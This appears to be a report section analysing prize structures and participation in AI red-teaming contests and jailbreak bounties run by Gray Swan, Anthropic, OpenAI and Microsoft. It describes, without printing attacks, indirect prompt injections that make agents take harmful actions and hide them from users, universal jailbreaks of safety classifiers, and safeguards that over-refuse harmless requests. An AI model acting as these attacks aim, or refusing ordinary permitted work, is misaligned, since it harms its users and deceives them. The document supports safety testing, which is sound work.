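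A refundable deposit would work with either structure. If the tester in the example loses $20 when the sponsor rejects a report, submitting is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is at least 7.8 per cent, or about one in 13. At that chance, the sponsor spends about $260 on reading for each accepted report and keeps about $240 in deposits. But deposits discourage people with little money and those who don't trust the judges, which could shut out some of the newcomers that small payments are supposed to attract.

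Automated entries that find real flaws are harder to deal with, because a sponsor has no reason to reject them. As in any crowded round, they raise the sponsor's costs if it pays a set price per finding, and reduce the other testers' earnings if the prize pool is shared. If the same common flaws keep earning money, the payments intended to bring human testers back will increasingly go to whoever can run the most scans. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is open to the public and faces the same problem. Dividing each flaw's reward among its finders at least leaves the largest payments for flaws that automated tools miss.

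## Records of AI contests that pay many testers

Gray Swan has held AI testing contests since September 2024 and has published much of what happened in them. No contest with a known prize split gave the whole prize fund to one winner, so the records don't allow a direct comparison between one large prize and many small ones. They can still show who earns money when a contest offers many kinds of small prize, how unevenly testers share the work, and how many people entered as the fund rose and fell.

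Automated judging makes the small prizes affordable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the late-2025 contest that CAISI helped to analyse. Testers submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. Human judging, at the $20 per report assumed earlier, would have cost about $1.35 million in a contest with $40,000 in prizes. Instead, software checked whether the agent had carried out the forbidden action, and in most scenarios a language model also scored its reply.

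### The $171,800 fund

The contest with the best-documented prizes ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Testers attacked agents built on 22 anonymous models and tried to trigger 44 listed behaviours, such as leaking confidential data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was the main sponsor, and several AI developers added money. The rules, in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, split the prize fund into five parts.

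| Part of the fund | Amount | How testers could earn it |
|---|---:|---|
| Rank ladders | $86,000 | $10,500 for the top 40 in each of the first two weeks, $20,000 for the top 60 in the third, and $45,000 for the top 100 overall |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Three pools of $15,000, each divided equally among breaks |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | $300 for the first tester to break a model on all of a week's behaviours |
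| Over-refusals | $10,000 | $500 for each of the 20 testers who found the most cases of a model refusing a harmless request |
| First-time breakers | $5,000 | $100 for each of the first 50 newcomers to score a break |

Half the money went to prizes based on rank, but prizes in the overall ranking fell very gradually. First place paid $2,000, fifth $1,000 and tenth $500 (Gray Swan, 2025). The first prize was 1.2 per cent of the whole fund. The top ten places received $10,000 in total, which left $35,000 for the other 90, an average of about $390 each.

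The first-break bounties were small first-finder prizes. The budget covered 86 of them, roughly one per model per week, so a tester who lost one race could immediately try to win another. The over-refusal prizes paid equal sums to a set number of top finishers, the form Ghosh and Kleinberg recommend for attracting entrants.

### Who earned money

Almost 2,000 people took part, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), but only 161, about 8 per cent, won cash. The top ten testers in the overall ranking won $53,712 between them, or 31 per cent of the fund, leaving an average of about $780 for each of the other 151 winners.

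Anyone with a single early break had a claim on a shared pool, but Gray Swan paid only testers who had earned at least $100 across all types of prize. This minimum limited payment to the most productive testers, which explains why only 161 were paid. The three pools together held less than $25 per participant, so most people who scored a few breaks and won nothing else would have fallen well short of $100.

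The pools also favoured people who worked early, because only the first 15,000 breaks counted. If that limit applied to each pool separately, each break in a full pool was worth $1, and later breaks earned nothing from that pool. The rules gave an example with 3,000 breaks worth $5 each, but testers found about 62,000 breaks over the month, more than three full pools could hold.

Earnings followed the overall ranking only loosely. The highest earner in the top ten ranked fourth and received $9,262, or 5.4 per cent of the fund. The overall winner received $7,332, and the tester in tenth place earned more than the one in fifth. Only $1,250 of the highest earner's money was for finishing fourth. That tester had 924 of the 62,000 breaks, and a proportional share of the pools would have been about $670. Most of the rest probably came from the weekly ladders and first-break bounties. With several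 kinds of prize, testers could earn a lot by being fast or by winning a particular week, even if they didn't lead overall.

The top five testers all finished with 924 breaks and were ranked by speed. A break counted once for each tester, model and behaviour, and 924 is exactly 44 behaviours on 21 models, so the leaders had probably broken nearly every available behaviour on every model. A larger first prize might have made them faster, but it could hardly have led them to find more breaks. Moldovanu and Sela's argument for a single prize depends on strong contestants having room to do more, so it is weak for a contest where several people reach the maximum score.

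A sponsor could avoid such a ceiling by rewarding something other than the number of breaks. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* describes a tiny contest, named after a hacker conference, that rewarded creativity and persistence over speed. It offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most impressed a panel of judges. Judges can't compare 62,000 breaks this way, so the approach suits a small contest or a few special prizes within a large one.

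### A fresh start each week

Gray Swan released new behaviours and models in four waves, one every Saturday. The first three waves lasted a week each, and the fourth about eight and a half days. Each of the first three had its own ranking, while breaks from the fourth counted towards the overall ranking.

These restarts gave latecomers a reason to join. At the start of the third wave, a tester with no breaks was far behind on the overall ladder but could still compete on equal terms for that wave's $20,000 ladder, the two remaining $15,000 pools, and about $13,000 in first-break bounties. These prizes totaled about $63,000, more than a third of the fund. In Konrad and Kovenock's model, prizes for individual rounds likewise keep trailing contestants interested. Gray Swan hasn't published weekly counts of active testers, so the record doesn't show how many latecomers joined or how many testers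 who had left early came back.

The $100 minimum creates a different reason to return, because smaller earnings carry over to future contests. For a tester who has earned $60 and expects to earn another $60 next time, returning would be worth $60 if Gray Swan paid at once. Under the carry-over rule it is worth $120, because the second contest also releases the money from the first. This larger incentive adds no cost for the sponsor.

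The effect is much weaker for someone with a balance of $5, who might need several more contests to reach $100. Withholding the money could also discourage people. If rewards work partly as a sign of ability, as Hofstetter and colleagues argued, a balance that testers can't spend may be a less convincing sign. The $100 prize for first-time breakers avoids this problem because it meets the minimum, so a newcomer gets cash for a single break. But the contest had only 50 of these prizes and almost 2,000 participants, so most newcomers had to be quick to get one.

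### Practice without prize money

Between paid contests, testers can practise in Gray Swan's weekly *Proving Ground* series, which its website marks "No prize money available". Every Wednesday, Gray Swan posts four new behaviours that testers can try to elicit from several models. Each success earns ten points towards a global ranking, and each behaviour a tester attempts adds a skill label to their public profile.

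The Proving Ground also rewards streaks of weekly participation. Testers can keep a streak going by logging in and attempting a challenge, even if they break nothing. Unlike the five payment types, streaks reward unsuccessful searches, but only with status, so they are a weak incentive for people who test for the money. A sponsor couldn't safely attach much cash to streaks because anyone can maintain one with very little effort.

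Unpaid practice fits Clark and Nilssen's model, in which contestants practise because they know a paid round is coming. Gray Swan likewise advertises the weekly challenges as preparation for its prize contests. It also benefits directly from the practice because, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, it uses data from its contest platform to train its commercial products.

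### Fifty testers did most of the work

The 464 testers in the late-2025 contest averaged 585 attempts each, but most contributed only occasionally. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 50 most active testers accounted for about 88 per cent of attempts, submissions and successful attacks.

| | 50 most active testers | Other 414 testers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of activity | 88% | 12% |
| Attempts per tester | about 4,800 | about 80 |
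| Breaks per tester | about 150 | about 2.5 |

The heavy testers made about 88 per cent of the attempts and found about 88 per cent of the breaks, so their success rate was close to everyone else's. They seem to have found more breaks mainly through persistence. They may still have been more skilled, because the comparison doesn't adjust for target difficulty, and a skilled tester who has finished the easy targets has to move on to hard ones.

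It would take about 60 occasional testers to replace the breaks found by one of these 50 people. A prize structure that attracted 100 more people like the other 414 would add only about 250 breaks, or 3 per cent. The total number of entrants is therefore a poor measure of success for a sponsor who wants many breaks, and the number of the most active testers who return is a better one.

Occasional testers could still be valuable if they found things that the regulars missed, but the evidence on this is mixed. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. Four of the families each came entirely from a different person, and the largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The fifth family came from nine people. These results show how much a sponsor can learn from one tester, but not whether those four people were among the most active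 testers.

Automation might explain such high activity, but the spring 2025 rules banned it and required people to write and submit every attack themselves. In the late-2025 contest, testers also worked through a web page. The heavy testers in that contest each made more than 200 attempts a day for three weeks. If they submitted by hand, at a minute per attempt, each spent about 80 hours. Even if together they had won the entire $40,000, they would have averaged $800 each, or about $10 an hour. Many could have earned more elsewhere, so the prizes were probably not their only reason for taking part.

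### The same series with different funds

Gray Swan (2024) reports that its first contest, in September and October 2024, had 631 participants, $40,000 in prizes and about 100,000 attempts on 25 models. It too had several kinds of prize. *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (Dziemian, 2024) invited people to jailbreak as many models as possible, as quickly as possible, and offered both bounties for jailbreaks and rewards for the top performers.

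| Contest | Prize fund | Testers | Testers per $1,000 | Attempts per tester |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chatbots, autumn 2024 | $40,000 | 631 | 15.8 | about 160 |
| Agents, spring 2025 | $171,800 | almost 2,000 | about 11.6 | about 900 |
| Indirect prompt injection, late 2025 | $40,000 | 464 | 11.6 | about 585 |

The size of the prize fund does not fully explain how many testers entered. The first and last contests had the same fund, but the last had 26 per cent fewer testers. Between the last two contests, the fund and the number of testers both fell by about 77 per cent, which on its own would suggest that entry rises in direct proportion to the fund. Several things besides the fund changed between the first and last contests.

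The tasks became harder. In the first contest, testers had to get chatbots to produce forbidden text. By late 2025, they had to make an agent carry out a harmful action and hide it from its user. The harder tasks may have deterred some people and led those who stayed to make more attempts, so a rise in attempts per tester doesn't necessarily mean that testers were more motivated.

The contests also differed in length. People have more time to hear about and join a month-long contest than a three-week one. They also have more time to make attempts, so the number of attempts per tester is a poor measure of how hard people worked in any given week.

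Publicity differed too. A Gray Swan post, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, advertised a draw for five Apple laptops in spring 2025 and offered better odds to people who invited friends. The draw could have attracted hundreds of testers however the prize fund was split. Some of them might have made one attempt and left, which would raise the number of entrants per $1,000 without adding much testing.

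Gray Swan may have drawn testers away from its own late-2025 contest. It also ran the *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) from 1 November to 14 December, offering $100,000 in cash and other prizes for attacks on computer networks, with or without an AI agent's help. Anyone who could do either kind of work had a reason to choose the contest with the larger prize fund. Gray Swan advertised the total fund before announcing how it would be split, so people who signed up early were responding to the total, as they were in Graff Zivin and Lyons' software contest.

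At most about a quarter of the spring's testers returned for the late-2025 contest, which had 464 testers. The share is lower if any of those 464 were new. This doesn't show that the spring prizes failed to keep people, because the later contest offered less money for a different task. It also doesn't show how many of the most active testers returned. Gray Swan could work out both the overall share and the number of most active testers who returned from its own accounts, since it already has to tell newcomers from returning testers to award the first-time prizes.

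### Repeats in 2026

Dziemian and colleagues planned to repeat the indirect prompt injection contest with new scenarios and models each time. It ran again in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026). Reflection, an AI developer, gives no prize funds or entry figures for these repeats. With those figures, researchers could follow the same kind of contest through six rounds, though the targets would still change between rounds.

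More frequent contests could affect testers in opposite ways. A tester who misses a prize in June can try again in July, before they forget what they learned or lose interest. But knowing that another contest is coming also makes it easier to skip the current one or, as in the model Konrad describes, to put less effort into it.

In October 2026, Gray Swan opened a larger version called Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn wrote about it on the day it opened, so his article contains no results, and neither he nor Reflection says how the money is split. To match the two 2025 contests' 11.6 testers per $1,000, it would need almost 3,500 testers. A lower turnout wouldn't show that the prizes had failed, because the contest targeted agents as companies deploy them, and these take more skill to attack.

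### Is the pool of testers shrinking?

Gray Swan's figures for the size of its community have risen. In late 2025 it claimed more than 6,600 members on its website, and a year later its Discord channel had about 15,000. In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) claimed more than 23,000 "red-teamers", but that figure may count something different, which could explain the apparent increase of 8,000 in six weeks.

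This growth seems to conflict with the view of Fredrikson, the chief executive, that fewer people are now able and willing to test frontier models. Both could be true, because a community can triple in size without adding anyone to the small group that does most of the work. The 464 testers in the late-2025 contest equalled about 7 per cent of the membership claimed at that time, and the 50 who did most of the work equalled less than 1 per cent.

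Fredrikson's claim that the community would be shrinking without Gray Swan's efforts is harder to check. He has a business interest in it, and the company has made several changes at once, so even a complete record of who returned wouldn't show which changes mattered.

He was more optimistic about training new testers, telling Kahn that an undergraduate, even one from a non-technical field, could probably become "pretty competent" without years of experience. If he is right, a sponsor can replace some of the testers it loses by paying for training or offering beginners' prizes. But competent newcomers may still make far fewer attempts than the 50 most active testers, who each made about 60 times as many as the average occasional tester.

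### Paying more for harder targets

If a contest counts every break equally, testers may focus too much on the weakest models. In late 2025, attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time on the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.5 per cent of the time on the strongest, Claude Opus 4.5. If a break of either model paid the same, an attempt on Gemini would earn a tester 17 times as much on average as an attempt on Claude.

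Harder breaks are also more useful to the sponsor. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against each model and tried them on the others. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. So one break on the strongest model can reveal a weakness in a dozen others, while another break on a weak model may add very little. For their collection of test attacks, they took at most nine for each pair of model and behaviour, and used only 2,679 of the 8,648 successful attacks.

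The spring 2025 rules partly corrected this imbalance by not counting a tester's second break of the same behaviour on the same model. Someone who had broken all 44 behaviours on a weak model had to move to a stronger one to earn more points. This may be why the three most resistant models each received between 98,000 and 119,000 attempts, while the three least resistant received between 57,000 and 76,000. In late 2025, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 19,600. Testers may have given up on the strongest model after repeated failures, as they do in Halac and colleagues' model, though Dziemian and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

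Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest in which teams competed for $10,000 by trying to get past several defences against indirect prompt injection. Each combination of a scenario, a language model and a defence was a separate level. Teams scored points for each level they solved, with bonus points for being among the first to solve it and for solving levels that few other teams did.

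The bonus for rare solutions has much the same effect as dividing each flaw's reward among its finders in crypto audit contests. Sponsors don't have to guess which targets will be hard, because the results determine the bonus. But teams can't know what a level is worth until the contest ends. Weaker teams also fall further behind, because they can solve only the levels that everyone else solves. A recurring contest could reduce this problem with a separate prize for newcomers, as Gray Swan did.

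The bonus for early solutions encourages teams to start at once, but a team that joins halfway through has already missed it on the easier levels. Gray Swan's weekly waves preserve some of the incentive to be quick and give latecomers new chances to compete on speed.

LLMail-Inject had 621 registrations, or 62 per $1,000, more than five times the rate of the spring 2025 contest. This doesn't show that its scoring system was five times as attractive, because registering takes less effort than making an attempt, and some people who entered in teams may have left the work to others. The ratio also favors contests with small funds, since a few hundred enthusiasts might enter for almost no money. A contest with a $100 prize and 50 entrants would have 500 testers per $1,000, more than any of these contests.

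### What testers get besides prize money

The cash prizes in the spring 2025 contest were fairly flat, but the full rewards may have been much steeper. The ten testers with the most breaks also qualified for fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. Suppose such an interview raises a tester's chance of getting a job by 10 percentage points, and the job is worth $50,000 more to them than their next-best option. The interview is then worth $5,000, two and a half times the cash prize for first place, so the largest drop in reward for that tester is between tenth and eleventh place.

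Other contests in the series offered similar rewards. Winners in 2024 got priority for jobs and internships, and Gray Swan planned to consider the best performers in the late-2025 network contest for private testing contracts. Comparing only the cash splits therefore understates how much a tester gains by finishing near the top. It also leaves out a reason for strong testers to stop entering contests, since those who get these jobs may lack the time or permission to compete.

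Researchers may value credit in a published paper. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) marks 16 names in its author list with trophy symbols. None of the 16 works at Microsoft, and most come from security companies or universities, so they appear to be prizewinning contestants. Authorship costs the organiser almost nothing, and offering it to more people doesn't reduce anyone's cash prize. People who need publications benefit most from it, while those who test under a pseudonym gain little.

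Some people enjoy the work. Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment, told Forbes that he began jailbreaking models for fun because it was sometimes funny to watch them fail. Over nearly a year, he competed in more than 1,000 challenges on Gray Swan's platform and earned $10,000, or less than $10 per challenge. As AI became more widespread, he also came to see the testing as important.

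A tester like Bettridge might keep returning under many prize splits, as long as the challenges stayed interesting. Journalists are more likely to meet enthusiasts who stay than people who leave after a few attempts. About 92 per cent of the spring 2025 testers won no cash, and we can't tell from one satisfied regular how many of them would have returned for $50.

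## Records of AI programmes with one top prize

Anthropic and OpenAI advertise their jailbreak programmes with a single large reward for a universal jailbreak, while Gray Swan's contests offer many small prizes. Anthropic's private rounds also pay for partial success, though, and in 2024 none of the testers it paid had met the standard for the full reward. OpenAI's terms are closer to a true first-finder prize, but it has not included results in its announcements.

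### Anthropic's first private round

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that 800 people applied. Anthropic used one of its own models to score the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. Only about 183 became active, meaning they made at least 15 queries and the safeguards blocked them at least three times.

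Anthropic turned away about half the applicants, so a larger prize could have doubled the number of applications without adding any testers. It might still have given the company better applicants to choose from or persuaded some of the 222 inactive invitees to start testing.

Testers had about two months to find one method that made the model answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic paid more for reports in which the model answered more questions. For most of the round, it also told testers which answers had passed and let them resubmit once.

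None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, so nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 to testers who answered a survey about their hours. If it had offered only a $15,000 prize for the first universal jailbreak, testers would have earned nothing for the same work.

Paying for partial success had drawbacks. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading system instead of defeating the safeguards, and that many of the answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied. They also acknowledge that testers, who earned their reward as soon as an answer reached half the detail of a full one, might have found stronger attacks with enough incentive to continue.

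### A public week with late prizes

Anthropic opened a newer version of the safeguards to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Testers had to get the model to answer eight questions, one per level, and an automated grader showed them whether each answer passed. The company offered no money at first, but on the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

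Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 testers, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The same post gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first question, so the tester count may leave out those who tried it and failed.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. It paid the two prizes it had promised and also rewarded the other two finishers, which raised the total from $30,000 to $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* calls the winners four teams, but only one of the winners Anthropic names had more than one member.

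People who started in the first two days did not expect any money, because the prizes had not yet been announced. Daily counts of new testers and hours could therefore have been used to estimate how much the prizes increased participation, but Anthropic published only totals for the week. The estimate would have been rough, since interest in a public challenge also changes from day to day for other reasons.

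The extra $25,000 can't have made anyone work harder that week, because nobody knew about it, but it could affect the next contest. Suppose a tester has a 5 per cent chance of finishing first and a 10 per cent chance of finishing later. If the rules offer $20,000 to the first finisher and nothing to anyone else, entering is worth $1,000 on average. If the tester also expects later finishers to receive $12,500 each, the average of the two extra payments, entering is worth $2,250.

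A sponsor that then paid only what it had promised would disappoint anyone who had counted on the extra money. Announcing in advance that later finishers will also be paid would avoid this, and would cost no more if the same people finished.

### Pay per hour and per tester

The figure Anthropic usually gives for the 2024 round, more than 3,000 hours of testing, is the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs, adjusted to match what testers reported in the survey. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that testers may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high and the hourly pay calculated from it too low.

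| Round | Total paid | Pay per hour | Pay per tester | Hours per tester |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024, actual | $95,000 | $20 | $519 | 26 |
| 2024, if one tester had won $15,000 and nobody else had earned anything | $15,000 | $3 | $82 | 26 |
| February 2025, actual | $55,000 | $15 | $162 | 11 |
| February 2025, as announced | $30,000 | $8 | $88 | 11 |

The confidence interval implies average pay of between $13 and $29 an hour in 2024. A single $15,000 award would have come to $5 an hour over 3,000 hours, or about $3 an hour using the average estimate of hours worked. Partial payments therefore raised average pay at least sixfold by letting Anthropic spend more in total than the advertised maximum for one report.

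These averages differ from what a typical tester earned. In February 2025, there were four winning entries among the 339 testers counted, or just over 1 per cent, and everyone else earned nothing. Gray Swan paid cash to about 8 per cent of testers in its contest that spring. Anthropic hasn't said how many people shared the $95,000 in 2024, but there could have been several dozen, since 85 reports remained after the company removed irrelevant and superseded ones.

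Testers in the 2024 round each worked more than twice as many hours as those in the public week in February, but over about two months. They averaged roughly three hours a week, compared with 11 in February, so the better-paid round drew less work per tester each week. The short deadline and instant grading in February may explain this, and the 2024 figure counts only active testers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prizes.

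### A steeper reward scale

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 in another private round. The company started with testers from the 2024 round and also invited new applicants. When the round ended, it moved the participants to a new programme for testing Claude Opus 4. This is evidence that some testers came back, but Anthropic gave no numbers. Fewer than half of those invited in 2024 became active, so the move doesn't show that participants did any work in the new programme.

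*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four versions of Anthropic's safeguards. A high-risk finding was a method that drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the full detail.

| Safeguard tested | Queries | High-risk findings | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
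| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first row may cover the May 2025 round, which tested the same model, but Cunningham and colleagues give no dates.

For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It paid more for universal jailbreaks than for methods that answered fewer questions. It also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each answer that reached three-quarters of the full detail. If these multipliers compound, eight such answers would raise the reward by 48 per cent. The multiplier gave testers a reason to go beyond half the detail, which had earned them nothing extra in 2024.

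The change moved money from partial successes towards the top, so it is the closest these records come to testing a steeper prize split. But Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions at the same time, gave testers free access to the model, and showed them sample questions with the grading criteria. The safeguards had also improved. Cunningham and colleagues report the number of queries but not the number of testers, so we can't tell from their figures whether the steeper scale drove away people who usually earned partial rewards.

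Free access can attract people who have no interest in testing. When counting queries, Cunningham and colleagues left out users whom the safeguards blocked 5 per cent of the time or less, because they might have been using the model for something other than testing. A sponsor that counted everyone with an account would overstate the number of participants.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, so a single award of $35,000 would have paid only about $20 an hour, which matches the average in 2024. This assumes that somebody won the full reward, but nobody found a universal jailbreak in that version.

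According to Anthropic's description in March 2026, its standing programme has no closing date and accepts applications at any time. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, with the amount depending on how detailed and accurate the answers it produces are. A second tester can therefore earn as much as the first by finding a different method. The programme is closer to payment per finding, with a very high standard for acceptance, than to a contest with one winner.

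### OpenAI's first-finder prizes

OpenAI has kept more closely to the first-finder model. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single successful prompt against ChatGPT agent and $10,000 for a set of several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes that autumn. Both let the company give smaller awards at its discretion.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize in April 2026 but dropped the $10,000 one, leaving only discretionary awards for everyone else. It also cut the number of questions from ten to five. A prompt with an 80 per cent chance of working on each question, independently of the others, would clear all ten about 11 per cent of the time and all five about 33 per cent of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, because a prompt that works on one question is more likely to work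 on the next, and the five questions may have been harder. Even so, winning the $25,000 may have taken a different amount of work than before.

As in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, testers couldn't know in advance what a partial success would earn. In Anthropic's private rounds, testers at least knew that the reward depended on the number of questions answered.

OpenAI made the programme permanent in July 2026 and applied the new $50,000 reward to both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. The reward therefore doubled for people already testing GPT-5.5, 18 days before that testing was due to end. OpenAI could estimate how much a larger top prize increases effort among existing entrants by comparing the hours these testers worked before and after the announcement. The estimate would need care because testers tend to work harder near a deadline and some would have switched to GPT-5.6.

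Doubling the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 doesn't make the expected payment to an average tester generous. Suppose 50 equally able testers, a hypothetical number, compete for one prize. A $50,000 prize would match the $519 per tester that Anthropic paid in 2024 only if there were at least a 52 per cent chance that someone would win it. A $25,000 prize would fall short even if a winner were certain.

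OpenAI doesn't report in any of these announcements how many people applied, how many it accepted or whether anyone had won an earlier prize. It may have raised the reward because nobody had won the old one, or because someone had and it wanted more findings. The increase alone therefore doesn't show whether $25,000 was too little.

### What vetting and secrecy hide

Both companies choose their testers and make them sign non-disclosure agreements. This is reasonable, since a working jailbreak could help someone cause serious harm, but vetting makes participation figures harder to interpret. If a programme has 100 testers in each of two successive rounds, the number of applicants may have stayed the same, or it may have halved while the sponsor accepted a larger share.

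Rules that make it easier to stay enrolled can also hide dropouts. OpenAI told past applicants to the GPT-5.5 programme that they did not need to reapply for the permanent one. This makes returning slightly easier, but it also keeps people on the list who have lost interest. A sponsor can measure retention clearly only by counting testers who do a minimum amount of work in both rounds, such as the 15 queries and three blocks that Anthropic required of active testers in 2024.

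Testers can't fill these gaps themselves. Under Anthropic's agreement, they may say they are in the programme, but they may not name other participants or discuss the questions, the models or any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. An outside researcher would struggle to find people who had left, and those people could not freely discuss the work.

The agreements don't require the companies to hide participation figures, though. Anthropic published its numbers of applicants, invitees, active testers and reports for 2024 without revealing anything that would help an attacker. It could do the same with the number of testers who returned.

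Hiding results may also affect how long people continue. In Halac and colleagues' model, it helps only if later finders still earn a share. Anthropic's standing programme meets that condition because it pays for each new method, but the GPT-5.5 programme did not guarantee later finders anything when it opened.

Non-disclosure agreements also limit recognition and publication, which are rewards that cost the sponsor little. Anthropic named the winners of the public week, who could use the result to show their skills to employers or clients. Testers in the private programmes can say that they took part but need permission to describe what they found. Researchers who need publications therefore have less reason to join, and the cash has to make up for the lost chance to publish.

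### Unclaimed tiers in the Inverse Scaling Prize

A sponsor can also award lower prizes but not the top ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran in two rounds in 2022, asked people to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Its $250,000 fund included a grand prize of $100,000, second prizes of $20,000 and third prizes of $5,000. The organisers awarded four third prizes in the first round and seven in the second, whose results came out in early 2023. They awarded none of the larger prizes, so they paid out $55,000, or 22 per cent of the fund.

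By the second deadline, entrants could see that nobody had won a large prize in the first round. The number of winners still rose, perhaps because the third prizes gave people a realistic goal, but that count doesn't show how many first-round entrants came back. The unclaimed prizes are poor evidence that no better examples existed, because the awards depended partly on the judges' standards, including how important they thought a task was.

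### What an unclaimed prize shows

A universal jailbreak can be tested more objectively, but an unclaimed prize can still make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of Anthropic's public week, but four entrants did in the next two. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it could have reported that nobody had succeeded in roughly 2,600 hours of testing (assuming people worked at a steady rate).

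In the later private rounds, testers found one universal jailbreak per 174,000 queries in the oldest system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, and none in 198,000 queries to the production version. If the production version had been just as easy to break, testers would still have found none about 32 per cent of the time. The unclaimed top reward is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard had improved.

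The smaller findings are more informative. If testers had made high-risk findings in the production version at the old system's rate, there would have been about a 12 per cent chance of their making no more than one. A sponsor that paid only for universal jailbreaks might never have heard about these partial successes. Both calculations treat every query as equally likely to succeed, a generous assumption given how much testers differ in skill.

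The two-stage filter shows how much that assumption matters. Its bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, a result with only about a 4 per cent chance if the filter had been as weak as the oldest system. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks in the filter, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme had plenty of queries but apparently lacked the right combination of skill, time and tools.

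A larger prize might not have brought those experts in. Cunningham and colleagues don't name them, but they thank AISI, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing versions of the system. People who test models for a salary may be unable to accept a bounty, or may not need one. A sponsor can instead reach them through a contract or partnership, and their results can show whether a prize went unclaimed because the safeguard was strong or because the testers who entered weren't skilled enough.

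Total hours can be misleading in a similar way. Active testers in 2024 averaged about 26 hours each. In the later rounds, testers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks in the oldest system, and 100 hours to find the one in the next system. Many people may therefore have stopped before they had a realistic chance of success. Suppose a tester needs 30 hours to learn how a safeguard works before having any chance of breaking it. Three hundred testers working ten hours each would put in 3,000 hours with no chance of success, while 30 testers working 100 hours each would put in the same total but have some chance of success during 2,100 of those hours.

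The choice of questions matters too, because a universal jailbreak has to work on the hardest one. In 2024, only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. A sponsor could make its prize almost impossible to win by adding one question that the model rarely answers, even if attackers could do serious harm without that answer.

A prize can also go unclaimed because the safeguard blocks too much. Sharma and colleagues report that the system tested in 2024 would have refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. Nobody won the full reward, but the company could not have released a system that refused so many harmless requests. The production version refused only 0.05 per cent of traffic, so the unclaimed reward for breaking it is evidence about a safeguard that people could use.
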